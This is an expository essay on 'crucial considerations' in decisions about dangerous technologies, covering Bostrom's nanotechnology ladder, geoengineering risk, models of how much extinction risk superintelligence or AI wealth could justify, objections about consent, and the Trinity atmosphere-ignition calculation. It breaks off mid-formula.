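# Crucial considerations in deciding whether to develop a dangerous technology

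## What a crucial consideration is

A crucial consideration is an argument, idea or fact that overturns a conclusion about what to pursue, rather than only adjusting it as an ordinary consideration would. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the term in *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy* (2014), a talk at an Oxford conference. He used it to describe a predicament in which the practical answer to a question keeps reversing as someone considers more arguments. One of his examples was whether to fund a powerful and dangerous technology.

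The decision is whether to fund, build, release or forgo a technology that might bring large benefits but might also do enormous harm. Few people face all four choices. In *Nanoethics and Technological Revolutions* (2006), Bostrom listed some of those who face at least one: inventors, funders of research, users, regulators, policy-makers, opinion leaders and voters. He complained that applied ethics had almost no direct advice for them, although it had plenty on war, euthanasia and the relations between doctors and patients. The same argument can be decisive for one of these people and irrelevant to another, because a regulator may be able to stop everyone's work while an inventor can stop only her own.

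Much of the reasoning about these decisions compares options by their expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. The sign of something is whether more of it is, on balance, good (positive) or bad (negative). Signs can be hard to settle even for familiar things. Bostrom's best guess in 2014 was that faster progress in computer hardware had a negative sign, because it would probably bring AI sooner and might let people build it with less understanding of what they were doing. In his slides for the talk, he put only a question mark beside economic growth.

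The harms that matter most in these calculations are existential catastrophes, meaning human extinction or another permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Accident risk is the chance that a technology causes a catastrophe nobody intended, for example if a dangerous microbe leaks from a laboratory. Misuse risk is the chance that someone uses the technology to cause a catastrophe on purpose, for example if a terrorist releases the same microbe.

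### Changing direction, as opposed to adjusting course

Bostrom introduced the idea with the example of a hiker in a forest who has a map, a compass and a heavy load of water. She is trying to follow her bearing more exactly, and to work out how much water she can pour away without running out before she arrives. These are normal considerations, and each helps her make slightly better progress. Then she finds that the magnet in her compass has come loose, so the needle's direction no longer has anything to do with north. Her calculations about the water may have been correct, but she no longer has reason to think she is walking towards her destination. She has no reason to turn round either, since a crucial consideration can remove the support for one conclusion without supporting another.

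The talk's informal definition is close to this picture. A crucial consideration is one that would overturn the conclusions people would otherwise reach about how to direct their efforts, or that might reveal the need for "a major change of direction or priority" and not just a minor correction. Bostrom also defined it more formally as a consideration that radically changes the expected value of pursuing some high-level subgoal. This version assumes a fixed standard of what matters in the end. For utilitarians, the standard is total well-being, and the best action is the one that produces the most of it. A subgoal is a broad plan for serving the standard, such as speeding up a certain technology, and a crucial consideration changes the estimate of the plan's worth without changing the standard. Bostrom used the informal wording for cases where the standard itself is in doubt, as utilitarianism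 can be.

For example, suppose a technology is worth +10 if it works and −500 if it causes an accident, and the chance of an accident is 1%. Its expected value is 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 500 = +4.9, so building it is better than doing nothing. If the project will cost 1 more than planned, the expected value falls to +3.9, and building it is still better. But if the engineers overlooked a way for the technology to fail, and the true chance of an accident is 3%, the expected value becomes 0.97 × 10 − 0.03 × 500 = −5.3, and the right decision is not to build it.

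The decision reverses when the chance of an accident exceeds 1.96%. Each additional percentage point lowers the expected value by 5.1, more than half of the technology's maximum benefit. An extra cost would have to reach 4.9 to cancel the gain. Because an accident would do far more harm than the technology could do good, a modest correction to a small probability can matter more than a large correction to the budget.

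Bostrom's two definitions do not always pick out the same arguments. If the chance of an accident were 1.9%, the expected value would be only +0.3, and an extra harm of 1 would reverse the decision without being a radical change. An argument showing that a good technology was a hundred times better than expected would be radical, but it would not change the decision to build it. It might still change how much else a funder should give up for the technology, which is presumably why the informal definition mentions priority as well as direction. Someone who has to say yes or no to a dangerous technology mainly needs to know whether an argument reverses the decision.

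Bostrom called an argument, idea or piece of data a "crucial consideration component" if it is not a crucial consideration on its own but has a substantial probability of playing a central role in one. Such components strike people as intriguing and possibly important, though they are not sure what to make of them. In the case of the same invented technology, one argument raises the chance of an accident from 1% to 1.5%, which leaves an expected value of about +2.4. A separate argument lowers the benefit from 10 to 7, which by itself leaves about +1.9. Neither changes the decision, but together they bring the expected value to −0.6. Someone who considered each argument separately, and set it aside because it didn't change the decision, would build the technology despite its negative expected value.

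### The nanotechnology ladder

A deliberation ladder is a series of crucial considerations about the same high-level subgoal that point in alternating directions. Bostrom's introductory example was voting. A citizen should vote, to help put the better candidate in office. But one vote is extremely unlikely to decide an election, so she should spend the time on something more useful. Yet the result affects millions of lives, so even a one-in-several-million chance of deciding it is worth a trip to the polling station. In his slides, Bostrom continued this way for ten steps and left the eleventh blank.

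The example that bears on technology policy is nanotechnology. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, points out that the term is now used broadly enough to include carbon nanotubes and scanning tunneling microscopes. Bostrom had in mind the more ambitious idea that the engineer Eric Drexler presented to the public in *Engines of Creation* in 1986. Drexler described "assemblers", molecular machines that could make almost anything from common materials, including more of themselves. Nobody has built one, and some researchers doubt that anyone can, but the ladder does not depend on whether assemblers are possible. Bostrom's slides have "X-Tech" where the talk has nanotechnology, and he remarked that the same template could apply to other technologies with upsides and downsides. He also credited Drexler with parts of the reasoning.

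The first step in the reasoning is that nanotechnology could have applications in medicine, manufacturing and clean energy, so it deserves funding. Drexler hoped for machines that repair human cells, and for houses, cars and computers cheap enough for almost anyone to have. The assumption at this stage is that people will use the technology only as its supporters intend.

That assumption is questionable because armies and terrorists could also use nanotechnology, perhaps to make new weapons of mass destruction that threaten humanity's existence. In that case, it looks better not to fund it. Drexler devoted a chapter to this danger, arguing that self-copying assemblers could become abundant within days, so the first state to have them could build a decisive military force with unprecedented speed. He also worried about accidents in which self-copying machines get loose and outcompete living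 things. Bostrom mentioned only the deliberate uses, but either danger could be enough to reverse the answer. The case against funding, however, depends on the questionable belief that the world will go without the technology if one party declines to fund it.

Suppose instead that someone will almost certainly develop nanotechnology sooner or later. If responsible people hold back, irresponsible people will do the work, and the risks will be even greater. So responsible people should fund it after all. This step depends on the counterfactual, or what would happen if the decision-maker did not develop the technology. Drexler had similarly argued that a researcher who abstains stops nothing, because others carry the work forward, and that a successful campaign against research in the democracies would merely let a more repressive state take the lead. This reasoning leaves open whether the responsible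 side needs the extra money to get there first.

If responsible developers are already ahead, more funding would be a mistake, because it would only make the technology arrive sooner and leave less time to prepare for the dangers. Drexler, too, thought the democracies were ahead, and he wanted them to keep a lead large enough to allow caution. He also opposed an all-out race by one side, but mainly because a frightened rival might attack while it still could. The argument about time assumes that people will use the extra years to prepare.

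Bostrom saw little sign that they would. There was virtually no serious preparation for nanotechnology, and he attributed to Drexler the explanation that people will take the prospect seriously only after a massive project to develop it is under way. If so, the time available for preparation is roughly the length of the project. A project that starts earlier begins with more primitive technology and takes longer to finish. As an invented example, a project that begins today might take twenty years, and one that begins ten years from now might take twelve. Starting today then brings nanotechnology two years sooner but allows eight more years of preparation. The conclusion is to launch the project at once and push as hard as possible. This argument has the same aim as the previous one, more time to prepare, but reaches the opposite policy. It assumes that only preparation aimed specifically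 at nanotechnology makes nanotechnology safer.

Other technologies could also make nanotechnology safer. Superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in practically every field, might remove or reduce nanotechnology's risks if it came first, and so might ubiquitous surveillance. Both could be very dangerous themselves. But Bostrom's technological completion conjecture is that people will eventually develop all possible generally useful technologies unless civilization collapses. If so, humanity must face those dangers anyway and can choose only the order. Bostrom thought nanotechnology would do nothing comparable to reduce the risks of AI. On this argument, nanotechnology should come later, and people who care about the outcome should oppose extra funding for it. This recommendation assumes that opposition has no side effects.

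Opposition could do harm. Drexler had warned that attempts to suppress research would alienate researchers who were concerned about the dangers, and would set potential allies against each other. Bostrom added that other scientists might see the opponents as anti-science and refuse to work with them on more specific problems. A small group is unlikely to change a national research budget, but it might persuade friendly scientists to add a safeguard or develop the technology slightly differently. So the group should not oppose nanotechnology. Bostrom stopped there, though he saw no clear reason to think he had reached the last consideration.

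The steps of the ladder are less tightly connected than they look, because "we" means different groups at different steps. Bostrom said that the word might mean the people in the room, the people of Britain, or the Western democracies. A group of democracies can be ahead in developing nanotechnology and can decide how much more to spend on it. The people in the room could do neither, and the argument about goodwill works only for a group that small. Some of the reversals therefore come from changing the decision-maker. A science ministry might reasonably stop at the argument about order while a small charity went on to the argument about goodwill, even if they agreed on all the facts.

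The action under discussion also changes. Most of the ladder concerns whether nanotechnology should get more funding, but the last step concerns whether to oppose that funding openly. The argument about goodwill reverses only the conclusion about campaigning against nanotechnology, so someone can believe that slower progress would be better and still decide that campaigning for it would backfire. Bostrom seems to have held something like this position, since later in the same talk he tentatively concluded that nanotechnology "looks bad" and that slower progress would be preferable.

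An argument also does not gain force by coming later. Bostrom phrased each step as if it outweighed everything before it, but he gave no numbers for any of them. Calculating expected value means putting all the arguments into one sum, not adopting the conclusion of the latest one. The danger from irresponsible developers might dominate that sum if they are a year behind and barely affect it if they are thirty years behind. The technology's benefits still count after someone raises its use in weapons. Each step is only a candidate for a crucial consideration until someone estimates how large its effect is.

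### Why broad goals produce ladders

Despite those reservations, the back-and-forth still needs explaining, and Bostrom's explanation starts with the breadth of a person's goal. He thought ladders are particularly likely for someone who tries to be a thoroughgoing utilitarian and takes the biggest questions seriously. A person who wants a healthy family, a successful career and some relaxation will probably meet far fewer of them.

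He illustrated the contrast with an imaginary secretary in Oxford's computer science department who sets up a mailing list so that colleagues don't have to enter every address by hand. This is plainly an improvement by the department's standards, with almost no downside. It is hard to say whether it is best for the whole long-term future. The list makes computer scientists slightly more productive, so its main effect might be to bring AI a little closer, and the secretary may have made the world worse in expectation. The two assessments use the same facts about the mailing list but count different ranges of consequences.

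Experience explains a good part of this. Billions of people have pursued ordinary human goals, tried many ways of reaching them and learned from the results, so the basics, such as the need to eat, are already known. Evolution may also have shaped human wants to fit the opportunities people can exploit. A utilitarian, by contrast, cares about what advanced civilizations do billions of years from now, and most of what matters on that scale is outside anyone's experience. This difference in experience seems to be the strongest of Bostrom's explanations. It applies especially to dangerous technologies, because people can't learn to prevent human extinction by studying repeated cases of it, the way engineers made aircraft safer by studying crashes.

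The goal itself can also be hard to understand. If the universe might be infinite, a utilitarian has to compare infinite amounts of well-being and explain how any action could change the total. Someone who wants a good career doesn't face this problem. For the utilitarian, an argument about how to count well-being can change the recommended action as much as any discovery about the technology.

Bostrom's remaining explanations concern the present moment. Humanity may be fairly close to a pivotal point in its history, perhaps the arrival of superintelligence. People would then be close enough to see some of the forces that will shape the future, but too far away for the best course of action to be obvious. Important new arguments would turn up often in such a period. These arguments would trouble ordinary planners less than utilitarians, because few people value raising a thousand children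 a thousand times as much as raising one, so the far future does not dominate their calculations as it can a utilitarian's.

He also suggested that people have only recently found some key concepts for thinking about these questions and have not finished working out their implications. This is the least developed of the explanations, but it is the only one that implies the reversals should become rarer as people exhaust the new concepts. If the reversals come mainly from the unfamiliarity of the far future, there is much less reason to expect them to stop.

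## When a chance of catastrophe is worth taking

In the invented example of a technology that might cause an accident, doing nothing had a value of zero, but real alternatives are rarely so neutral. People who go without a technology still face the diseases, poverty or dangers it might have removed. If these are bad enough, even a large chance of catastrophe may be worth taking.

### The great downside dilemma

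Seth Baum (2014) named this choice the "great downside dilemma" in *The Great Downside Dilemma For Risky Emerging Technologies*. Civilization can either take a risk that will greatly improve the human condition if it goes well but may destroy civilization if it doesn't, or decline the risk and forgo the benefit.

Baum started by asking whether his readers would play Russian roulette for a million dollars, with one bullet in a six-chamber revolver. He guessed that most would refuse, as he would. But someone who is broke, has a chronic illness she can't afford to treat and may not have many years left could reasonably consider it. Though the gun is just as dangerous for her, she has less to lose and the money could do more for her. Baum thought that civilization's decisions about dangerous technologies depend in the same way on how bad life would be without them.

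Baum's main example was stratospheric geoengineering, a proposal to cool the planet by putting particles into the upper atmosphere to block some sunlight. When he wrote in 2014, the technology did not exist, but it attracted interest because it looked feasible and affordable and because greenhouse gas emissions kept rising. It would do nothing about the carbon dioxide that is making the oceans more acidic, and it would change regional rainfall patterns, but Baum was more worried about what would happen if the geoengineering stopped.

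By his figures, the particles leave the stratosphere within about five to ten years, so people would have to keep replacing them. If they stopped abruptly, temperatures would rise quickly towards the level they would have reached without geoengineering. Farmers might not know what to plant, because the crops suited to a region would change too quickly. Competent managers would have every reason to keep replacing the particles, but a war or a pandemic could prevent them. The sudden warming would then hit people who were already struggling with that disaster. Baum thought this "double catastrophe" could even lead to human extinction.

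The danger depends heavily on how long the programme has to run. Greenhouse warming could last for centuries or millennia, and Baum cited a risk analysis that put the chance of nuclear war at 0.1% to 1% a year. He wrote that this makes a nuclear war virtually certain over hundreds or thousands of years. At 1% a year, the cumulative chance does reach 95% after about 300 years, but at 0.1% that takes about 3,000. If people could end the programme safely after a century, the chance of a nuclear war by then would be between 10% and 63%, which is too wide a range to settle the decision.

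Unchecked warming might be catastrophic too. Above a wet-bulb temperature of 35°C (a measure that combines heat and humidity), people cannot cool themselves by sweating, so they die unless they find air conditioning. Under some scenarios, much of the world's land would sometimes pass that limit. Baum thought no one could yet say whether geoengineering was worth the risk, and he saw no need to decide at once.

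He did, however, find it plausible that civilization could endure the worst of ordinary warming yet collapse after an abrupt halt. In that case, he suggested, it may be best to abstain, however painful the warming gets and however unlikely a halt would be. This is much stricter than the roulette example, in which a sick player can accept a one-in-six chance of death to escape misery. Baum gave civilization's survival this priority because he counted all the generations that might come later. If their lives count, suffering today is not enough to justify the gamble, but a threat to civilization's survival could be.

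Baum described such a threat in his discussion of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI capable across a wide range of domains. Suppose that AGI has a 50% chance of killing everyone, but that without it humanity has a 60% chance of dying out from something else. If a successful AGI would remove those other dangers, launching it raises humanity's chance of survival from 40% to 50%. An argument about nuclear weapons can therefore reverse a decision about AI, even if nobody changes their estimate of how dangerous the AI is. Baum concluded that people can make desperate gambles less attractive by improving conditions elsewhere. For example, cutting emissions reduces both the harm from ordinary warming and the jump in temperature that would follow if geoengineering stopped.

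### Surgery instead of roulette

Several writers have compared the development of advanced AI to Russian roulette. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) rejected that comparison and likened it instead to bypass surgery for a patient with severe heart disease. Without surgery, she can expect to live for several more months, with a small daily risk of death that accumulates. Surgery might kill her, but if it succeeds, she gains many years of better health. Bostrom argues that everyone alive is in her position, because about 170,000 people die every day, mostly from age-related and other medical causes, and superintelligence might find ways to cure disease and reverse ageing.

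His heart patient is similar to Baum's sick and penniless gambler, but the two pictures differ in who is at risk. Each person alive today will die without new medicine, but humanity won't die with them, because people have children. Surgery is therefore a good comparison for an individual's position but a poor one for humanity's, unless something is likely to wipe out humanity anyway.

Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. He assumes that people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it. Let *x* be the probability that the launch kills everyone at once. Life expectancy after a launch is then (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years, and launching increases life expectancy if

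(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, which means *x* < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%.

At a risk of exactly 97%, the average is 42 years, two more than people would have had otherwise.

The 40 years are roughly the difference between global life expectancy at birth, about 73, and the median age of the world's population, a little over 30. The 1,400 years are how long someone would live on average if they always had the death rate of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, about 0.07% a year. Bostrom considers this estimate conservative, because superintelligence might also prevent many of the accidents and infections that kill young people.

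The threshold depends heavily on the number of extra years. If superintelligence added only 20 years, perhaps because ageing proved too hard to treat, launching would be worthwhile if (1 − *x*) × 60 > 40, so the risk would have to be below one third. Bostrom also allows for changes in the quality of life. If life after the launch were twice as good, the thresholds for the longer and shorter extensions would rise to about 99% and 67%. If it were half as good, the threshold for the longer extension would still be 94%, but with only 20 extra years launching would not be worthwhile even at zero risk, because 60 years of half-quality life are worth less than 40 ordinary ones.

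A figure as high as 97% depends on several assumptions. The first is that the choice is now or never, so nobody can make the technology safer first. (Bostrom drops this assumption later in the paper, and most of his results then favour fairly short delays.) The second is that failure kills everyone immediately, which leaves out partial disasters and outcomes that people might consider worse than death, such as permanent enslavement. The third is that success extends everybody's life, including the lives of people who can't afford good medical care now. The last is that nobody gets more than the 40 years without superintelligence. If ordinary medicine could slow ageing, people would have more to lose from a failed launch and less to gain from a successful one.

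The model also treats every year of life as equally valuable, whenever it comes and however many years a person has already had. Bostrom doubts that most people would agree. Few would accept a coin flip that kills them at once if they lose and doubles their remaining years, plus one extra year, if they win, even though the bet is favourable on average. He later uses a standard formula in which additional years gradually lose value, at a rate typical of health economics studies. With fixed lifespans of 40, 60 and 1,400 years, that formula lowers the 97% threshold to about 93% and the one-third threshold to about 26%.

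Discounting has a larger effect. At the 3% annual rate that Bostrom calls "medium", a year of life a century from now counts for only about a twentieth of a year today. The go/no-go threshold with discounting is

1 − (1/1,400 + 0.03) / (1/40 + 0.03) ≈ 44%,

where 1/40 and 1/1,400 are the annual death rates before and after a successful launch. So someone who accepts all of Bostrom's medical assumptions, but cares somewhat less about the distant future, should refuse a risk of 50%. It is not obvious that people should discount their own later years like this. But the 97% depends on not doing so as much as it depends on the medicine.

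### Counting people who do not exist yet

The most important assumption is whose lives to count. Bostrom's model uses a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. An impersonal view also counts people who may or may not come to exist, depending on what we do now. Both views count the years of life that existing people would lose to extinction, but the impersonal view also counts all the lives that would have come afterwards.

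Bostrom had explored the impersonal view much earlier, in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), which begins with an apparent argument for speed. An advanced civilization could settle other stars. If about 10 billion people could live around an average star, the Virgo Supercluster (the large group of galaxies that includes our own) could hold 10²³ people. Every second of delay in settling it would then lose more than ten trillion potential lives. So it seems a utilitarian would have to develop technology as fast as possible.

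The conclusion reverses when the utilitarian considers the chance that nobody will ever settle the stars. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people today could realistically speed up or delay settlement by years or decades. Suppose, for simplicity, that the usable future lasts one billion equally valuable years. A delay of 10 million years then loses 1% of the total value, and one additional percentage point of existential risk loses the same amount in expectation. Since the actual span is several billion years, Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. Standard utilitarians should therefore put safety far ahead of speed.

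The two views differ widely over a hypothetical technology that has a 20% chance of causing extinction if people introduce it today and a 19% chance if they wait a century. It offers the same 1,400 years as Bostrom's superintelligence, so introducing it today gives existing people an average of 1,120 more years. If one in forty of them dies each year, only about 8% will still be alive after a century, so by waiting they lose nearly everything they stood to gain. On the impersonal view, a century's delay hardly matters compared with a one-percentage-point reduction in extinction risk. It is therefore better to wait, as long as a century without the technology adds less than one percentage point of existential risk from other sources.

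This reversal depends on being able to wait. If the choice were now or never, someone with the impersonal view might also accept a very high risk, because a civilization that permanently gave up advanced technology would lose most of its potential too. *Astronomical Waste* argues for delay where delay makes people safer, but it does not support a permanent ban. Nor does it directly contradict the 97% threshold, which applies when the alternative is never launching.

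The person-affecting side of the 2026 paper puts numbers on reasoning that Bostrom had set out in 2003. He considered what follows if the only people who matter are those who already exist or will come to exist in any case. If none of them could live long enough to benefit from settling the stars, each person would lose about 40 years of life to extinction. That would be a terrible loss, but roughly on the scale of world poverty and disease, so preventing it would not automatically take priority. But if there is even a 1% chance that some people alive today will survive that long, perhaps thanks to treatments for ageing, the possible benefit to them may be so large that speed becomes about as important as safety.

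Both views have consequences that are hard to accept. The person-affecting view gives us no reason to object to the end of humanity if it makes no existing person's life worse. The utilitarian form of the impersonal view implies that we should be willing to let everyone now alive, and many thousands of generations of their descendants, die of old age to make extinction slightly less likely. Bostrom has described the person-affecting view as one possible member of a "moral parliament", which gives weight to several moral theories, but he does not claim that it is correct.

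### What greater wealth is worth

People hope AI will help them live longer, and it might also make them much richer. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones asked how much existential risk the added wealth could justify. He published this working paper in an economics journal as *The AI Dilemma* (2024).

In the working paper's first model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption per person by about 10% but carries a small chance of ending humanity. Jones valued a year of life in the United States at about $250,000. Consumption per person was about $40,000, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption. If the annual risk is 1%, the expected loss from continuing for another year is equivalent to about 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% gain, so people should continue. If the risk is 2%, the loss is about 12%, and they should never start.

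As people get richer, extra consumption adds less to their well-being, and they have more to lose by dying. At an extinction risk of 1% a year, they should stop using the AI once a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. How soon that happens depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a parameter, γ (gamma). If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, and people should use the AI for 40 years. By then they would be 55 times richer and would have accepted a total extinction risk of about one in three. If γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have taken a total risk of 4%.

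Jones's second model, like Bostrom's, has a single moment of danger at the start. Without AI, consumption grows at 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, so life expectancy is 100 years. With AI, consumption either grows at 10% a year or becomes infinite immediately. In some cases AI also halves the death rate, which raises life expectancy to 200 years. The table lists the highest risk of extinction worth accepting in each case.

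| Benefits of AI in Jones's model | γ = 1.01 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite consumption | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10% growth and half the death rate | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |
| Infinite consumption and half the death rate | 95% | 30% | 27% |

With γ at 2 or 3, even infinite wealth is worth almost no risk, because there is a limit to how good consumption can make a life and Americans in the model are already fairly close to it. There is no limit when γ is 1 or below, so people should accept any risk short of certain death in return for infinite consumption. Jones found that conclusion unappealing and pointed out that a large literature in economics uses values above 1.

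Longer life greatly raises the acceptable risk at every value of γ, except where that risk is already close to 100%. Jones explains that death from disease and death in a catastrophe are "in the same units". His formula adds the annual death rate to a discount rate, which he set at 1%. Halving the death rate reduces the sum from 2% to 1.5%, which alone justifies a risk of 1 − 1.5/2 = 25%. This is essentially the calculation behind Bostrom's go/no-go threshold, with discounting and a more modest medical breakthrough. The additional wealth adds only a few percentage points when γ is 2 or 3.

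So for anyone who accepts a γ of 2 or more, whether AI will greatly extend people's lives is a crucial consideration, but how rich it will make them usually isn't. If a new technology can only raise output, the model gives little reason to accept even a 10% chance that it kills everyone.

Jones got a more surprising result when he gave greater weight to the future. If AI brings only wealth, the acceptable risk falls, as *Astronomical Waste* would suggest, and approaches zero as discounting disappears. But if AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises above 90%, even with γ at 3. Future generations live longer too, and because Jones held the birth rate constant, a lower death rate also makes the population grow faster forever. To test whether this growth explained the result, he considered a world in which the same number of people are born every year. Doubling their lifespans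 would still justify a 50% risk of extinction.

This is compatible with Bostrom's argument for safety because the choices are different. Jones's planner must use the AI at once or give up its benefits permanently, whereas the utilitarian in *Astronomical Waste* can wait and have the benefits later. Jones acknowledged that it may be best to delay until the risk can't fall any further, and to apply calculations like his then. Counting future people makes it more important both to survive and to get the benefits eventually. It favours a gamble only if waiting would not make the gamble safer.

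### Averages, fairness and consent

Jones ended by warning that his method treats a 10% chance of human extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person has the same chance of dying in both cases. Many people feel that extinction is much worse, and he noted that this could justify more caution.

The same equivalence leads to an objection to Bostrom's threshold. A footnote in his paper allows the probability of catastrophe to stand for the expected fraction of people who die when superintelligence is launched. If a launch were certain to kill 97% of the world's population and give the other 3% an average of 1,400 more years, average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 42, exactly as it does in the gamble with everyone's lives. Most people would consider this deal an atrocity. Yet anyone who cares even slightly about future generations seems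 to have a reason to prefer it to the gamble, because it leaves well over 200 million survivors who can have children. If the deal is an atrocity, it is hard to see how the gamble could be acceptable.

Bostrom replies that the simple model shows only that launching at a 97% risk would increase life expectancy, not that the risk is acceptable. The model leaves out distribution and the declining value of additional years. He has also suggested that there may be a moral difference between going out to kill a random group of people and allowing technological progress to continue. The deal also produces extremely unequal outcomes, and some people object to unequal outcomes even when everyone had the same chance.

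The first part of the reply is a fair reading of the model, so nobody should quote the 97% as a recommendation. The point about killing also has some force, though less if the developers know how likely their technology is to kill people. The appeal to equality is the least convincing part, since a failed gamble produces equality only by killing everyone.

Taking distribution into account doesn't necessarily lead to more caution, either. Bostrom points out that old, sick or poor people have less to lose from an early launch and less time to wait for a safer one, so a policy that gives extra weight to the worst off would favour launching sooner. Jones similarly found that people with low consumption should be more willing than rich people to gamble with their lives for higher living standards. An early launch may be worth the risk for a dying 80-year-old in a poor country but not for a healthy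 20-year-old in a rich one.

This argument assumes that the poor and sick would share in the benefits. Suppose instead that everyone faces the same danger but only one person in ten receives the new medicine. Average life expectancy after a successful launch would be 176 years, and the threshold would still be 77%, but nine people in ten would be risking their lives with nothing to gain. This inequality doesn't show up in the average, and it should matter a great deal to a prioritarian (someone who gives extra weight to the worst off).

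Bostrom also considers the view that a human life is like a cup, full at about 70 years, so that extra years add little. The young would then have much more to lose from a failed launch than the old would gain from a successful one, so it would be right to wait considerably longer. He rejects the view because people associate old age with illness and loneliness, which the imagined medicine would remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people value the time they have left, but weaker evidence about whether they, or anyone else, would stake their lives on getting a thousand more years.

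The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström doubts that they would. In his 2026 essay *Full speed ahead!*, he describes Bostrom as one of the thinkers who have most influenced him on AI, but calls the case for accelerating AI abhorrent in the present circumstances. He objects that the calculation is about people's well-being and largely ignores what they want. He writes that the average person, asked what risk of an AI apocalypse would be worth taking for the chance to live to 1,000, wouldn't say 95%, or even 1%, and would most likely react with disbelief that anyone would ask.

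Häggström offers no survey, but the guess is plausible. People who cared only about their own lifespans and refused a 1% risk would have to value all the extra centuries at less than about five months of ordinary life, and hardly anyone values longer life that little. Some who refuse may not believe the offer. Others presumably care about things outside the calculation, such as whether humanity continues. Bostrom does discuss people's concern for their relatives, and suggests that the love of the old for their grandchildren and of the young for their parents may roughly cancel out. But Bostrom considers only people alive now, and Häggström says that he himself cares about future generations. So even an analysis devoted to existing people leaves out something that at least some of them want.

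It is harder to say how much weight that concern should have. Bostrom has argued that voters and governments care little about people who might be born thousands of years from now. Most public spending reflects this, but caring little about distant generations is very different from not caring whether any exist.

Häggström also accuses Bostrom of a "motte-and-bailey", which means advancing a bold claim and retreating to a more modest one when challenged. The bold claim would be that humanity should hurry towards superintelligence. The modest one is that hurrying follows from certain assumptions, which Bostrom need not share. The accusation is only partly fair. The paper's subtitle restricts it to existing people, and Bostrom states that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. But he also says without qualification that surgery is the appropriate analogy, and Häggström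 worries about busy officials, who are more likely to remember the analogy than the qualifications.

Häggström's remaining objection would stand even if every number in the model were right. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi driver stuck at a rising drawbridge with a family in the back. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Each passenger with 40 years left would lose almost five months of life expectancy to save five minutes, so Bostrom's method would reject the jump. But the driver at least asks the passengers, and they can refuse.

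The comparison with surgery exposes Bostrom to an objection about consent, because a surgeon who is certain that an operation is in a patient's interest still needs the patient's agreement. Häggström complains that Bostrom does not mention consent. He accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, which even he thinks might be too much. Instead, he asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence.

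A majority vote would be much better than a decision by a few companies, but it would not be consent in the medical sense, because patients can't vote to have someone else operated on. The people who voted no would face the same risk as those who voted yes, and people not yet born would have no vote. A vote against launching would also bind a minority, including people close to death who would gladly take the chance. Häggström could answer that withholding a possible cure from someone is not as bad as exposing her to a new danger against her will. That is a common moral conviction, but a calculation of life expectancy doesn't account for it.

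Voters would also need to know roughly how large the danger is. Jones called his figures for the annual risk "completely made up", and Bostrom's tables cover initial risks from 1% to 99%.

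## The risk of an accident

Before the United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, physicists had to work out whether the explosion could set fire to the atmosphere and kill everyone on Earth. They correctly concluded that it could not. But anyone who relies on such a calculation also has to consider the chance that it contains a mistake.

### The Trinity calculation

In 1942, in a group of about eight physicists at Berkeley, Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere. Air is mostly nitrogen, and nitrogen nuclei can release energy when they collide and react. If a bomb made the air hot enough, the reacting nitrogen might heat the air around it, and the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer was alarmed enough to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Hans Bethe, who led the bomb project's theoretical division,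 calculated that the reaction was "incredibly unlikely". He told the story in a 1991 interview that Horgan published in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*.

Teller later gave the problem to Emil Konopinski. In August 1946, a year after the Trinity test, Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in a Los Alamos report. They compared the energy that reacting nitrogen adds to the air with the energy the hot air loses. Most of the loss is radiation, which passes through the surrounding air without heating it much. The reaction can spread only if the air gains more energy than it loses.

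Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other, so the three physicists deliberately exaggerated the danger, for example by assuming that the nuclei react whenever they collide. Even so, the energy losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. The margin became worryingly small at extreme temperatures, but only bombs far larger than any under consideration could produce them. A further cooling effect would also occur at those temperatures.

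They nonetheless cautioned at the end that some less simple kind of burning might still sustain itself in the atmosphere, and that even a fire that died out within a few hundred metres might spread catastrophic contamination around the world. Because their argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis, they called further work "highly desirable".

Bethe told Horgan that his only worry at the test was that a component he had helped design would fail. Compton was less sure, according to the writer Pearl Buck, who interviewed him in 1959. In Horgan's summary, Compton approved the test after calculating that the odds of disaster were slightly less than one in three million, though other retellings put the odds at three in a million. Bethe replied that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton and that there had been no chance at all of disaster.

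Later work supports Bethe. In 1979, two physicists at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory calculated that even the oceans would burn only if they contained twenty times as much deuterium (heavy hydrogen) as they do and someone set off a 20-million-megaton bomb in them. But nobody had that result in 1945. In October of that year, Teller himself wrote that the first test had been riskier than a hydrogen bomb would be, because the physicists had been extrapolating further from known facts. He was defending the hydrogen bomb, so he had a motive to say this. Still, he was right to link the risk to extrapolation, since almost all of it came from the possibility that the physics was wrong. If the physics was correct, the chance of igniting the atmosphere was practically zero.

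### When the safety argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, expressed this idea as a formula. Experts who calculate the probability of a catastrophe are really calculating it on the assumption that their argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the actual probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

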